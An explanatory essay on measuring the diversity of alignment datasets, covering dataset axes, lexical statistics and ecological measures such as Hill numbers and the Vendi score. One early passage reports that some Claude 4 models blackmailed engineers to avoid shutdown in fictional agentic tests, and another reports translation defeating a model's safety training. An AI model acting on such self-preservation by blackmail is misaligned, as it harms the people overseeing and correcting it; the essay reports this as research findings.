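# Measuring the diversity of alignment datasets

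## What does it mean to call an alignment dataset diverse?

A large language model first learns to produce text by predicting the next fragment across an enormous body of writing. This teaches it language and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but no settled way of treating its users. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Examples used to make the model behave as its developers intend form an alignment dataset. Such a dataset may contain refusals of dangerous requests, pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred, advice on ethical problems, or conversations labeled as unsafe.

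In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues released 1,000 examples for models that reason in writing before they answer. In one example, a user asks where certain witnesses live or work in order to harass or threaten them. The request is followed by reasoning that the user's intent is plain and the harassment policy calls for a refusal, and then by a three-sentence refusal. Fine-tuning scores the model only on how well it predicts the reasoning and the answer, given the request, and adjusts the model to make that text more likely.

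Developers want a model to behave well even in situations unlike those in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution generalization, and it can fail badly. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat with a user and no tool use. In the test, the model was an agent that operated software by itself. Other researchers at Anthropic have said that the test differs from simple chat because the model works through a long run of tool use and comes across the opportunity for harm along the way.

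Alignment datasets are often praised as "diverse", but the word means little unless it is clear what varies.

### What can vary

The request about witnesses has at least six features that a dataset's makers could change.

| Axis | In the witness example | A change on this axis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A plain question in English | The same question in slang, or in Swahili |
| Topic | Witnesses | A journalist, a former partner |
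| Type of harm | Harassment | Fraud, self-harm |
| Setting | One message in a chat | An agent with a search tool finds the addresses in the middle of an errand |
| Response | A short refusal with a reason | A refusal that also explains how lawyers contact witnesses |
| Principle | Do not help anyone intimidate others | Admit your own mistakes |

Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 harmful requests, each on a different topic, from forged prescriptions to stolen passwords, and pairs every one with the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The dataset is diverse in topic but not in response, and if all the requests are single chat messages, it isn't diverse in setting either. A reader told only that the dataset covers 1,000 topics would not know this.

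*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds four datasets from one set of harmful prompts, HEx-PHI, so any count of topics or harms is the same for all four. They differ in their responses. The first dataset pairs every prompt with the same refusal, and the second draws at random from ten stock refusals. The third uses the safe replies that the model Qwen3-8B gave to each prompt. The fourth, which is the most varied, uses Qwen3-8B's rewrites of those replies in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones.

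An axis of diversity can matter even if it seems superficial, as language does. For some models, translating a harmful request is enough to defeat the training, even though the meaning stays the same. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested this by translating harmful requests out of English. The open model Olmo 3.1 complied with none of 200 English requests from the HarmBench test set, but with 13.7% of the translated versions. Other models did not show this effect. Qwen3.5's compliance rate stayed below 1% throughout, and Llama 3.3 complied more often in English than in translation.

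Seth Herd, in the post *Broadening the training set for alignment*, sorts the axes into two groups, the types of decision a model practises and the contexts in which a given decision comes up. Adding new types of decision supplies a training signal where there was none. Herd's examples, which are far from ordinary chatbot work, are whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control, what to do about a strong argument that the model's real goal differs from its stated one, and whether to steer people towards a world they would probably like better. Broadening the contexts means keeping the decision and varying the details, the length, and the room the model has to reason, which teaches the model which features of a situation it should ignore.

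Herd also argues that "out of distribution" is too blunt a term, because how far a test lies from the training data, and in which direction, matters more than whether it lies outside. In Herd's example, a network is trained on forks with three or five tines. A fork with four tines falls between the training examples, a fork with six differs from them in only one respect, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, differs in several.

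The ways forks vary, such as their number of tines, are easy to list. In the comments on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, one reader objected that nobody has a good way to say what the relevant dimensions are for language models, or even what is in or out of distribution. Herd agreed and gave an example that makes the problem harder. Training for honesty might teach a model honesty in general, or some narrower concept it has also learned to represent, such as honesty when someone can check. The six axes listed above are a convenience for people, and a model may divide the same examples differently.

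### Diversity, size, balance and coverage of use

Size is the property most easily mistaken for diversity. Neuwinger and colleagues began with 2,500 harmful prompts in English and ended with 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with empty slots, translated the template, wrote two paraphrases of it, and filled the slots of each version up to five times, sometimes with harmless terms to produce matching harmless requests. The prompts vary in language, phrasing and named entities. But every harmful variant must keep the intent of its original, so the dataset contains at most 2,500 distinct harmful intentions. The researchers acknowledge that the scale comes from varying each original prompt, and they found diminishing gains from adding more paraphrases or fillings.

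Two datasets can include the same number of types of harm but differ in balance, which is how evenly their examples are spread across those types. Suppose two datasets of 1,000 examples both include ten types. One has 100 examples of each, while the other has 910 about fraud and ten of each remaining type. Training on the second dataset gives a model few examples of anything except fraud. An effective number, which the next section explains, combines the number of types and their balance in one figure.

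Another sense of diversity is coverage of use, the share of situations a deployed model will meet that resemble something in its training data. The perfectly balanced dataset of ten harms has poor coverage of use if the model will mostly operate email and databases. Coverage of use can't be measured from the dataset alone because it depends on where the model is deployed. The literature does not always keep the two ideas separate. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) defines diversity as the degree of "variation and coverage" across examples, then lists coverage of the domains that matter in deployment as a separate property. It distinguishes diversity more clearly from a lack of duplicates, since a dataset can span many topics and contain repeats within each, while a narrow dataset can have no repeats.

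The variety of what a model writes after training is a different matter from the variety of the data that trained it.

### Categories as evidence

Wang and colleagues made diversity the first principle of STAR-1 and supported the claim carefully. They drew up eight categories of harm from published taxonomies and company policies, and collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. People wrote some of the requests by hand, language models generated others, and others came from templates.

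They then removed near-duplicates, partly by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The usual gauge of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two such lists, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 to identify requests that were too alike. This step and two filters that compare words left 40,961 requests. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers, GPT-4o graded them, and 2,368 examples earned full marks.

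The last cut, to 1,000 examples, is meant to balance the data across sources and categories. Each example gets a discard score based on the share of the remaining data that comes from its source and the share that falls in its category. If both shares are at least average, the score is their product; otherwise it is zero. An example whose source supplies 20% of the data and whose category makes up 30% gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The procedure deletes the example with the highest score, recalculates and repeats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is still uneven, because some categories had few examples of high enough quality.

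This is more evidence than most datasets offer, but it covers only two labels, source and category, and both have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues left out any request that GPT-4o could not place in the eight categories, including borderline ones such as politically controversial requests, though they describe the taxonomy as ensuring "comprehensive" coverage. The 18 sources are not all independent, since according to the paper two of them sample from one older Anthropic dataset and another two draw on a second. Every request in STAR-1 is harmful, so a chart of the eight harm categories cannot show that harmless requests are missing. Models trained on STAR-1 began to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests of this kind, the rate at which two models avoided such refusals rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while average safety fell from 94.0%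 to 90.3%.

Training on STAR-1 made five models safer, by 40 percentage points on average. The experiments on the cause compared examples with high and lower grades, and examples with and without the reasoning. None removed the balancing step, so they don't measure how much diversity contributed.

### Counting words

Lexical statistics measure variety of wording. The oldest is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "I can't help with that. I can't assist with that" has ten words, six of them different, for a ratio of 0.6. Repeating it ten times lowers the ratio to 0.06. The distinct n-gram rate is the same ratio calculated for n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words in a row.

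Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a collection repeat one another. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. One scores each text against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means repetition. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) reports one minus self-BLEU, so that higher means more diverse.

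N-gram entropy takes account of how evenly the sequences occur. If *p* is the share of all n-grams that a particular one makes up, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

with the sum running over every different n-gram. Eight equally common sequences give an entropy of 3. If one of the eight dominates, the figure falls towards zero.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets and to a control group of general instruction data. Only 4.8% of two-word sequences in WildJailbreak's responses were distinct, against 20.5% in the control. WildGuardMix's single-word entropy was 12.30 for prompts and responses together, slightly above the control's 12.18, but 11.11 for responses alone, against the control's 12.05. The varied prompts had hidden the repetition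 in the responses, which are what the model learns to produce.

Liu and colleagues blame this repetition for false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. As they raised the share of safety examples in the training mix from zero to 40%, a small Llama model's false refusal rate rose from 63% to 84%. The link is plausible, but the experiment changed the number of refusals the model saw without changing their variety, so adding more varied refusals might have had the same effect.

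Longer texts reuse more words, which makes them look less diverse by these statistics. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) scored 500 news articles and then only the first three sentences of each. The n-gram diversity score, which adds up the distinct rates for sequences of one to four words, was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings. Shaib and colleagues advise reporting length beside every score, and they do not consider scores for texts of different lengths meaningfully comparable. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The instruction dataset Open Assistant looks more varied than Alpaca, another instruction dataset, when diversity is measured by how far the text compresses, but less varied when it is measured by counting long sequences that recur across texts.

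More fundamentally, these measures detect only differences in wording. They would give a high score to a thousand inventive rewordings of the question about witnesses and a low score to a thousand different crimes placed in one fixed sentence frame. Neuwinger and colleagues offer a statistic of this kind as evidence of variety, reporting that around 70% of the terms that fill their harmful slots are distinct. This is good evidence that the fillings vary, but it doesn't measure how much the 2,500 requests around them vary.

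Many papers present several kinds of evidence. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety dataset of adversarial prompts, reports type-token ratios, self-BLEU, the entropy of the distribution over harm categories, a table of jailbreak tactics, and a scatter plot. Such plots use a method such as t-SNE or UMAP to reduce embeddings from hundreds of dimensions to two, with one dot per example. A wide spread of dots is meant to show a wide range of meanings, but both methods distort distances.

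### What the open datasets contain

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough census of the field, covering how and why researchers made 144 open datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and five other languages have one dataset each. Nearly two years later, Neuwinger and colleagues still describe safety data as heavily centred on English, in culture as well as language.

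The review also found very few datasets of natural conversation between users and models. About half of the 144 are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and 26 are generated from human-written templates. One of these, HolisticBias, turns 26 sentence frames and some 600 descriptive terms into 459,800 test cases. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 (20.6%) consist entirely of prompts written by language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their material from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. Röttger and colleagues read this reuse as a sign of a maturing field, but it is a problem for diversity because a developer who pools several recent datasets may be pooling the same prompts.

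Most of these collections exist to test models. Only six of the 144 (4.2%) consist of good interactions made specifically for training, so the census is indirect evidence about alignment datasets in the strict sense. But developers also train on prompts from the others, as STAR-1's list of sources shows, so the gaps carry over into training data.

### The case for borrowing

In the opinion paper *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) argue that researchers call datasets diverse without saying in what respect or how they know. They cite an evaluation set that its creators said covered a diverse range of genres, but that later critics found hardly diverse. Without a shared measure, the two sides had no way to settle the disagreement. Nguyen and Ploeger urge NLP researchers to learn from ecologists, sociologists and linguists, who have debated how to measure variety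 for decades.

Three components of diversity come from ecology. Richness is the number of kinds, evenness is how equally the examples are spread across them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Separating these components helps explain why more data doesn't always mean more diversity. Adding examples can increase richness or leave it unchanged, but it can easily reduce evenness if most of the new examples belong to a kind that was already common.

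Nguyen and Ploeger borrow from the social sciences the practice of testing the measure itself. The tests check whether it captures everything it is meant to measure, gives consistent results, and can distinguish datasets that everyone agrees are different. Few diversity measures for text have been tested this way. Nguyen and Ploeger also warn that embedding-based scores show how similar the examples are but not what is missing, and that optimizing for a diversity score may reduce quality and relevance.

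They concede that ideas from ecology may not fit features of text that do not fall into categories. An ecologist counting birds can usually rely on an agreed list of species, but there are several ways to categorize harmful requests. Wang and colleagues drew up eight categories of their own, while Neuwinger and colleagues sorted their prompts by the taxonomy of an earlier safety benchmark, LinguaSafe.

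## How many effective kinds of example does a dataset contain?

Ecologists faced this question earlier with species, and two indices that combine richness and evenness in one number became standard. Shannon entropy uses the same formula as n-gram entropy, with *p* now the share of individuals that belong to a given species. It measures how uncertain an observer would be about the species of an individual picked at random. Simpson's index, Σ *p*², is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. Because it falls as diversity rises, ecologists often report 1 − Σ *p*², called the Gini–Simpson index.

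### Why entropy is not diversity

*The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (Hurlbert, 1971) proposed abandoning the term "species diversity". Ecologists had defined it in so many ways that it conveyed only "something to do with community structure". Any index that combines richness with evenness has to weight one against the other, and without an agreed definition, ecologists had no objective way to choose the weights. Two reasonable indices could therefore rank the same communities in opposite orders. Hurlbert particularly criticized entropy, because no ecologist had explained what a number of bits per individual meant for the plants and animals concerned.

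Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, answered that the concept was sound but that ecologists had confused it with their indices. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who used the radius as the volume would get dangerously wrong results. Most people would agree that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, yet its entropy is only a third higher, at 4 bits compared with 3. The Gini–Simpson index is even less informative for communities with many species. By Hurlbert's figures, communities of 2, 10 and 100 equally common species score 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, so a tenfold increase from 10 species to 100 raises the index by only 0.09.

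Jost's remedy is to convert the index into the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same value. This number is exp(*H*) for entropy with natural logarithms and 1/Σ *p*² for Simpson's index, and it behaves as a count should. Jost describes researchers who find an entropy of 4.5 before a treatment and 4.1 after it, and conclude that the difference is small. But the effective number of species has fallen from 90 to 60, a loss of a third of the diversity.

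Robert MacArthur had already applied this conversion to entropy in 1965. In his attack on the concept of diversity, Hurlbert applied it to Simpson's index and hoped that ecologists would not give the result the "unhelpful label" of diversity.

Some safety research still uses raw entropy. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects test prompts for models that take both images and text. Half of each candidate's diversity score is the change it would make to the entropy of the harm categories, divided by log *K*, where *K* is the number of categories. This does little harm when picking the next prompt, because the candidate that raises entropy most also raises the effective number of categories most. But entropy divided by log *K* would describe a finished dataset poorly. A dataset that covers eight of sixteen categories evenly has three quarters of the maximum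 entropy but only half the maximum effective number of categories.

### The Hill number

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that richness and the converted forms of both indices belong to one family. The Hill number of order *q* is

*D*_q = (Σ *p*^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over every kind that occurs. At *q* = 0 each term equals 1, so the sum simply counts the kinds. At *q* = 2 the formula reduces to 1/Σ *p*². At *q* = 1 the exponent would require a division by zero, but the formula has a limit there. The logarithm of *D*_q is ln(Σ *p*^q) divided by 1 − *q*. Both parts go to zero as *q* approaches 1, and by L'Hôpital's rule their ratio approaches the ratio of their derivatives, which is −Σ *p* ln *p*. The Hill number of order 1 is therefore exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), the exponential of Shannon entropy. As *q* grows without limit, the Hill number approaches one divided by the largest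 share, so that, as Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) note in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, only the most common kind counts.

Take the uneven dataset from the previous section, with 910 prompts about fraud and ten about each of nine other harms.

| Order *q* | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count of categories | 10 |
| 1 | exp(0.91 × 0.094 + 9 × 0.01 × 4.605) = exp(0.500) | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) = 1 / 0.829 | 1.21 |
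| ∞ | 1 / 0.91 | 1.10 |

*How to address sampling issues in biodiversity measurement?* (Roswell, 2021), a summary of a guide by Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree, describes a Hill number as an average of rarity, which helps explain how ten categories can count for less than two. The rarity of a prompt is one divided by its category's share of the dataset. Each fraud prompt has a rarity of about 1.1, and each of the other 90 prompts has a rarity of 100. Over all 1,000 prompts, the ordinary average is 10, the geometric mean is 1.65 and the harmonic mean is 1.21. These are the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2. Every prompt counts once in all three averages. As *Estimating Mean Rarity*, the documentation for Roswell's software, points out, the order *q* changes only the scale on which one takes the average, and therefore how much the 90 rare prompts can raise it.

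Dividing an effective number by the number of kinds gives a simple measure of evenness, which equals 1 if all kinds are equally common. For the fraud-heavy dataset it is 0.165 at *q* = 1. Published safety datasets are usually more even. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 test prompts in Kazakh, with between 506 and 562 in each of 11 categories, and its effective number is still about 10.99 at *q* = 2. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a team of AI agents to build a test set of 23,446 prompts under seven broad headings. Toxicity has 7,552 prompts and the smallest heading, "Child & Sexual", has 1,069. The effective number of headings is 5.6 at *q* = 1 and 4.8 at *q* = 2.

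A higher score isn't always better. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that Hill numbers are highest for a uniform distribution, which may not be what the data's users need. The developer of an alignment dataset could have good reason to include more examples of a harm that is common in deployment or hard for models to recognize. A kind's share also doesn't indicate its importance. Hurlbert's example was the chestnut blight fungus, which has very low productivity in the forests of the eastern United States but has had a major influence on them.

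### The replication principle

The replication principle generalizes Jost's intuition about eight and sixteen species. If two equally large collections have the same diversity and no kinds in common, pooling them should double the diversity. Hill numbers satisfy this principle at every order. Pooling halves each kind's share, which multiplies each *p*^q by 2^(−q). The pooled sum includes the terms from both collections, so it is 2^(1 − q) times the sum for either one. Raising the pooled sum to the power 1/(1 − *q*) gives exactly twice the original Hill number.

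Suppose a developer adds 1,000 prompts to the fraud-heavy dataset, 910 about hacking and ten about each of nine other harms, all absent from the original. The effective numbers double, to 20, 3.30 and 2.41 at orders 0, 1 and 2. The entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1.72, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.17 to 0.59. A reader would have trouble telling from these two indices alone that the variety had doubled.

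Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that Hill numbers of every order satisfy the replication principle. In a second theorem, Leinster proved that only the Hill numbers satisfy both this principle and five further conditions. A recent genetics paper, *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), relies on this result to count how many parts of the genome effectively contribute to a trait. The paper shows that a rival measure of the same quantity violates the principle, because it doubles only when the contributions are perfectly even. However, Leinster's second theorem does not determine which order *q* to use.

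### Diversity profiles

The choice of *q* can determine which of two datasets counts as more diverse. A dataset with four categories and 250 prompts in each has an effective number of 4 at every order. The fraud-heavy dataset's effective number falls from 10 at *q* = 0 to 3.44 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.65 at *q* = 1. The fraud-heavy dataset therefore counts as more diverse when *q* is below about 0.43 and less diverse when *q* is above it.

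For this reason ecologists plot a diversity profile, a curve of the Hill number against *q*, usually from 0 to 2. A flat profile means that the kinds are equally common, and a steep drop means that a few of them dominate. In one of Jost's examples, a community has a richness of 100, an entropy of 3.91 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.967, which are hard to compare. Converted to effective numbers, they become 100, 50 and 30, which clearly show the dominance. If one dataset's profile lies above another's along its whole length, that dataset is more diverse whichever of these orders is used. If the profiles cross, choosing a single order to report also decides which dataset ranks as more diverse.

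Effective numbers therefore answer only part of Hurlbert's complaint. They give the indices a common unit with a plain meaning, and they remove some apparent disagreements, since Simpson's index, its inverse and its complement all convert to the Hill number of order 2. But the problem of how to weight richness against evenness remains, because the weighting depends on the choice of *q*. In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto imagine a biologist who must recommend which of two sites to open to development, one with more species and the other with a more even mix. The sites' profiles cross, so the ranking depends on *q*. Newman and Peres-Neto argue that no scientific fact settles which order to use, because choosing a value of *q* means judging which species matter. Jost singles out *q* = 1 as the only order that weights every species exactly by its frequency, without favouring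 rare or common ones. This is a good reason to make it the default, but it doesn't refute Newman and Peres-Neto, since someone may want to favour rare species.

With alignment data, the purpose of the measurement can at least narrow the choice of *q*. A developer who worries that the dataset leaves out some harm entirely should look near *q* = 0, where a kind with ten examples counts as much as a kind with 910. However, the count of kinds is also the figure most sensitive to kinds the sample misses. A developer who worries that one type of request will dominate training should look at *q* = 2. *Metric Hub* recommends comparing several orders in any case.

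### How much does a second dataset add?

Developers often pool datasets and need to know whether a new one adds anything the old one lacks. Ecologists ask the same question about sites within a region. They follow Robert Whittaker in distinguishing alpha diversity (the average diversity within a site), beta diversity (how much the sites differ), and gamma diversity (the diversity of all the sites pooled).

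At order 1, alpha is the exponential of the average entropy of the separate collections, weighted by their size. Gamma is the exponential of the pooled entropy. Beta is gamma divided by alpha, which can be read as the effective number of distinct collections. It equals 1 if all the collections have the same mix, and it equals the actual number of collections if they are equally large and share nothing. The averaging has to come before the exponential, because averaging the effective numbers directly can produce an alpha larger than gamma, which makes no sense.

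Suppose dataset A has 250 prompts each on fraud, harassment, weapons and self-harm, and dataset B has 250 each on weapons, self-harm, drugs and privacy. Both have an effective number of 4, so alpha is 4. Weapons and self-harm each make up 1/4 of the pooled 2,000 prompts, and the other four harms make up 1/8 each. The pooled entropy is 2 × ¼ ln 4 + 4 × ⅛ ln 8 = 1.733, so gamma is e^1.733 = 5.66 and beta is 5.66 / 4 = 1.41.

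| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamma | 6 | 5.66 | 5.33 |
| Beta | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |

Adding B thus increases the effective number of kinds by 41% at *q* = 1, for twice as many prompts.

Raw indices would badly understate the gain. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared between them. The average diversity of the two communities should be half their pooled diversity, as it is when measured in effective numbers. The ratio is 0.85 with entropies and 0.99 with the Gini–Simpson index, which makes the communities look almost identical. The same error appears in real data. Jost reanalysed counts of 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest, where a typical species was more than 30 times as common at one level as at the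 other. The ratio of Gini–Simpson indices was 0.95, but the ratio of effective numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.50 for two communities with no species in common.

Beta alone doesn't show whether pooling is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has 100 prompts on each of ten harms, including fraud, and adds 9,000 more prompts about fraud. The pooled dataset is 91% fraud and 1% each of the other harms, so at *q* = 1 the effective number falls from 10 to 1.65. Beta is 1.31, which reflects the difference between the two collections but not the loss of diversity. To detect that loss, the developer has to compare gamma with the original dataset's effective number. The developer could avoid most of the loss by adding only a small sample of the new prompts.

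Collections of unequal size cause a further problem at orders other than 1. Researchers have proposed several definitions of alpha, but Jost found that none keeps all the properties alpha has at order 1. *How to partition diversity* (2014) defines "raw" and "normalised" versions of alpha and beta that account differently for the sizes of the parts. For datasets of very different sizes, it is simplest to stay with *q* = 1 or to compare equally large samples.

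Ecologists have also argued over whether beta should be gamma divided by alpha or gamma minus alpha. Jost thinks both are right, with subtraction applying to entropies and division to effective numbers. Newman and Peres-Neto see this too as a difference of priorities. Going from 10 kinds to 20 adds as many kinds as going from 20 to 30, but it doubles the variety instead of increasing it by half.

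### The categories decide the number

The effective number of kinds depends on how someone chooses to divide the dataset into categories. Suppose the makers of the fraud-heavy dataset decide that fraud is too broad and split it into ten types, from forged prescriptions to fake charities, with 91 prompts each. The dataset now has 19 categories, and its effective number rises from 1.65 to 13.4 at *q* = 1 and from 1.21 to 11.9 at *q* = 2, even though the prompts are the same. Splitting a category can never lower a Hill number, so a developer can always raise the score by drawing finer distinctions.

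Zhu and colleagues divided their seven headings into 51 categories and those into 265 subcategories, so the richness of the same 23,446 prompts is 7, 51 or 265, depending on the level. They had first asked language models to list every possible type of harm, but the lists changed between attempts and left gaps. They then merged the taxonomies of existing benchmarks, which produced overlaps. Defamation, for example, appears under "Human Rights" if the victim is a person and under "Malicious Use" if it is typically a company. Counting categories treats these two kinds of defamation as if they differed from each other as much as either differs from a request for bomb-making instructions.

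Effective numbers from different category schemes are therefore not comparable. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* has 10.99 effective categories and SafetyFlow has 5.6, but this does not mean that the Kazakh prompts cover twice as many harms. That comparison would require the same labeller to sort both sets of prompts into the same categories.

Ecologists have a version of this problem, even with their agreed lists of species. According to *Species diversity* (Encyclopedia of Environmetrics, 2002), the concept of a species, and how finely specialists divide a group, vary from one group of organisms to another. The problem is acute for viruses. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) calculated Hill numbers for coronavirus sequences from the United Kingdom under two standard classifications, the fine-grained Pango lineages and the coarser Nextstrain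 clades. The levels differed, as expected, but so did the trends over time, which is more worrying because a researcher could reach different conclusions about how diversity was changing by switching classifications.

Automatic clustering removes the need for a fixed list of kinds, but deciding what counts as the same kind still takes judgment. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used the Hill number of order 1 to measure the variety of claims that 27 language models make about 155 topics. They chose it because richness ignores how often a model makes each claim, and because the logarithmic scale of entropy prevents meaningful comparisons. To define the kinds, they used a model to split the responses into about 70 million claims, then grouped claims that imply each other. Two people who rated the quality of 100 of the resulting clusters agreed only moderately,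 with a correlation of 0.44. A language model used as a judge rated the clusters 4.17 out of 5 on average, but its judgments also put the rate of claims wrongly left out of a cluster at 13.79%. Such a claim can count as its own kind and inflate the effective number.

Even a perfect classification would discard variation within each category. Pasarkar and Dieng list this among the main shortcomings of Hill numbers, which require known classes and ignore how similar their members are. In the second half of 2021, almost all British coronavirus samples belonged to the Delta variant, but the virus kept accumulating mutations. Nielsen and colleagues found that Hill numbers captured this diversification poorly because most of it happened within a single class.

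## How should near-duplicates and similar examples be counted?

A Hill number treats any two examples as either the same kind or completely different. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts about defaming a person, defaming a company and making a bomb therefore has an effective number of 3, even though the first two topics are similar. A thousand rewordings of one request count as 1,000 kinds or as one, depending on whether the developer gives each version its own category. Several measures avoid this choice by using degrees of similarity.

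### Rao's quadratic entropy

The statistician C. R. Rao proposed measuring the average difference between two individuals picked at random:

*Q* = Σ_i Σ_j *d*_ij *p*_i *p*_j

Here *p*_i is the share of kind *i*, and *d*_ij is the difference between kinds *i* and *j*, from 0 for identical kinds to 1 for completely different ones. Two equally common prompts with a similarity of 0.8 have a difference of 0.2. A random pair contains two different prompts half the time, so *Q* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

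If all kinds are completely distinct, *Q* equals the Gini–Simpson index and so levels off as diversity grows. Researchers still rely heavily on closely related measures. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 embedding-based measures and found that the most common was mean pairwise distance. This is Rao's entropy for equally weighted examples, except that it leaves out the comparison of each example with itself.

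### The Leinster–Cobbold number

In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold put similarity inside the Hill number itself. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a short derivation. Each term *p*_i^q in the Hill number is *p*_i times *p*_i^(q − 1). Leinster and Cobbold keep the first factor, and in the second they replace the share of kind *i* with its average similarity to an individual picked at random:

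(*Zp*)_i = Σ_j *z*_ij *p*_j

*D*_q = (Σ_i *p*_i (*Zp*)_i^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

where *z*_ij is the similarity between kinds *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains (*Zp*)_i as the "ordinariness" of a kind, which is high if the kind is common or resembles common kinds. At *q* = 1 the formula has the limit exp(−Σ *p*_i ln (*Zp*)_i), and at *q* = 2 it equals 1/(1 − *Q*), which converts Rao's entropy into an effective number.

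Suppose the two kinds of defamation have a similarity of 0.9 and neither resembles bomb-making. The ordinariness of each kind of defamation is (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63, and that of bomb-making is 0.33. The effective number at *q* = 1 is then 1.96. Merging the two kinds of defamation into one category would give 1.89, so the split adds very little, which is appropriate because the two kinds are so similar.

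Counting similarity between kinds can only raise a kind's ordinariness, so the Leinster–Cobbold number never exceeds the Hill number of the same order. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which sets out the measure for AI-generated images of places, incorrectly states the reverse.

Someone still has to supply the similarities. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes how biologists can base them on shared DNA, the time since two species diverged or, when better data isn't available, the species' positions in a taxonomy. For text, researchers usually compute them from embeddings.

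### The Vendi score, step by step

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) extended effective numbers to examples that nobody has sorted into kinds. The calculation starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of examples. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.8, the rows of *K* are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Dividing *K* by the number of examples, *n* = 2, gives (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5).

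Next, we find the eigenvalues of this table. A number λ is an eigenvalue if multiplying the table by some list of weights *v* only rescales the weights by λ, so that (*K*/*n*)*v* = λ*v*. Multiplying the table by the weights (1, 1) gives (0.9, 0.9), so one eigenvalue is 0.9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), so the other is 0.1. Loosely, 0.9 reflects what the prompts share and 0.1 reflects how they differ.

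The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues:

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

For the two prompts this is exp(0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303) = exp(0.325) = 1.38.

Eigenvalues can serve as shares because they add up to 1 and none is negative. They add up to 1 because their sum equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which has *n* entries of 1/*n*. They are never negative if the similarity function is positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity is. Human judgments may not meet this condition. If a person marks A and B as identical, and B and C as identical, but A and C as completely different, one eigenvalue is negative and the score is undefined.

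Pasarkar and Dieng proved that if every pair of examples is either identical or wholly distinct, the nonzero eigenvalues equal each kind's share of the examples. The Vendi score is then the Hill number of order 1. The score ranges from 1, when all examples are identical, to *n*, when all *n* examples are wholly distinct.

### Why two sound measures disagree

The Leinster–Cobbold number for the same two prompts is only 1.11. Each prompt has an ordinariness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the number is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 at every order. Both measures give 1 for identical prompts and 2 for completely distinct ones, but they give different values for partly similar ones.

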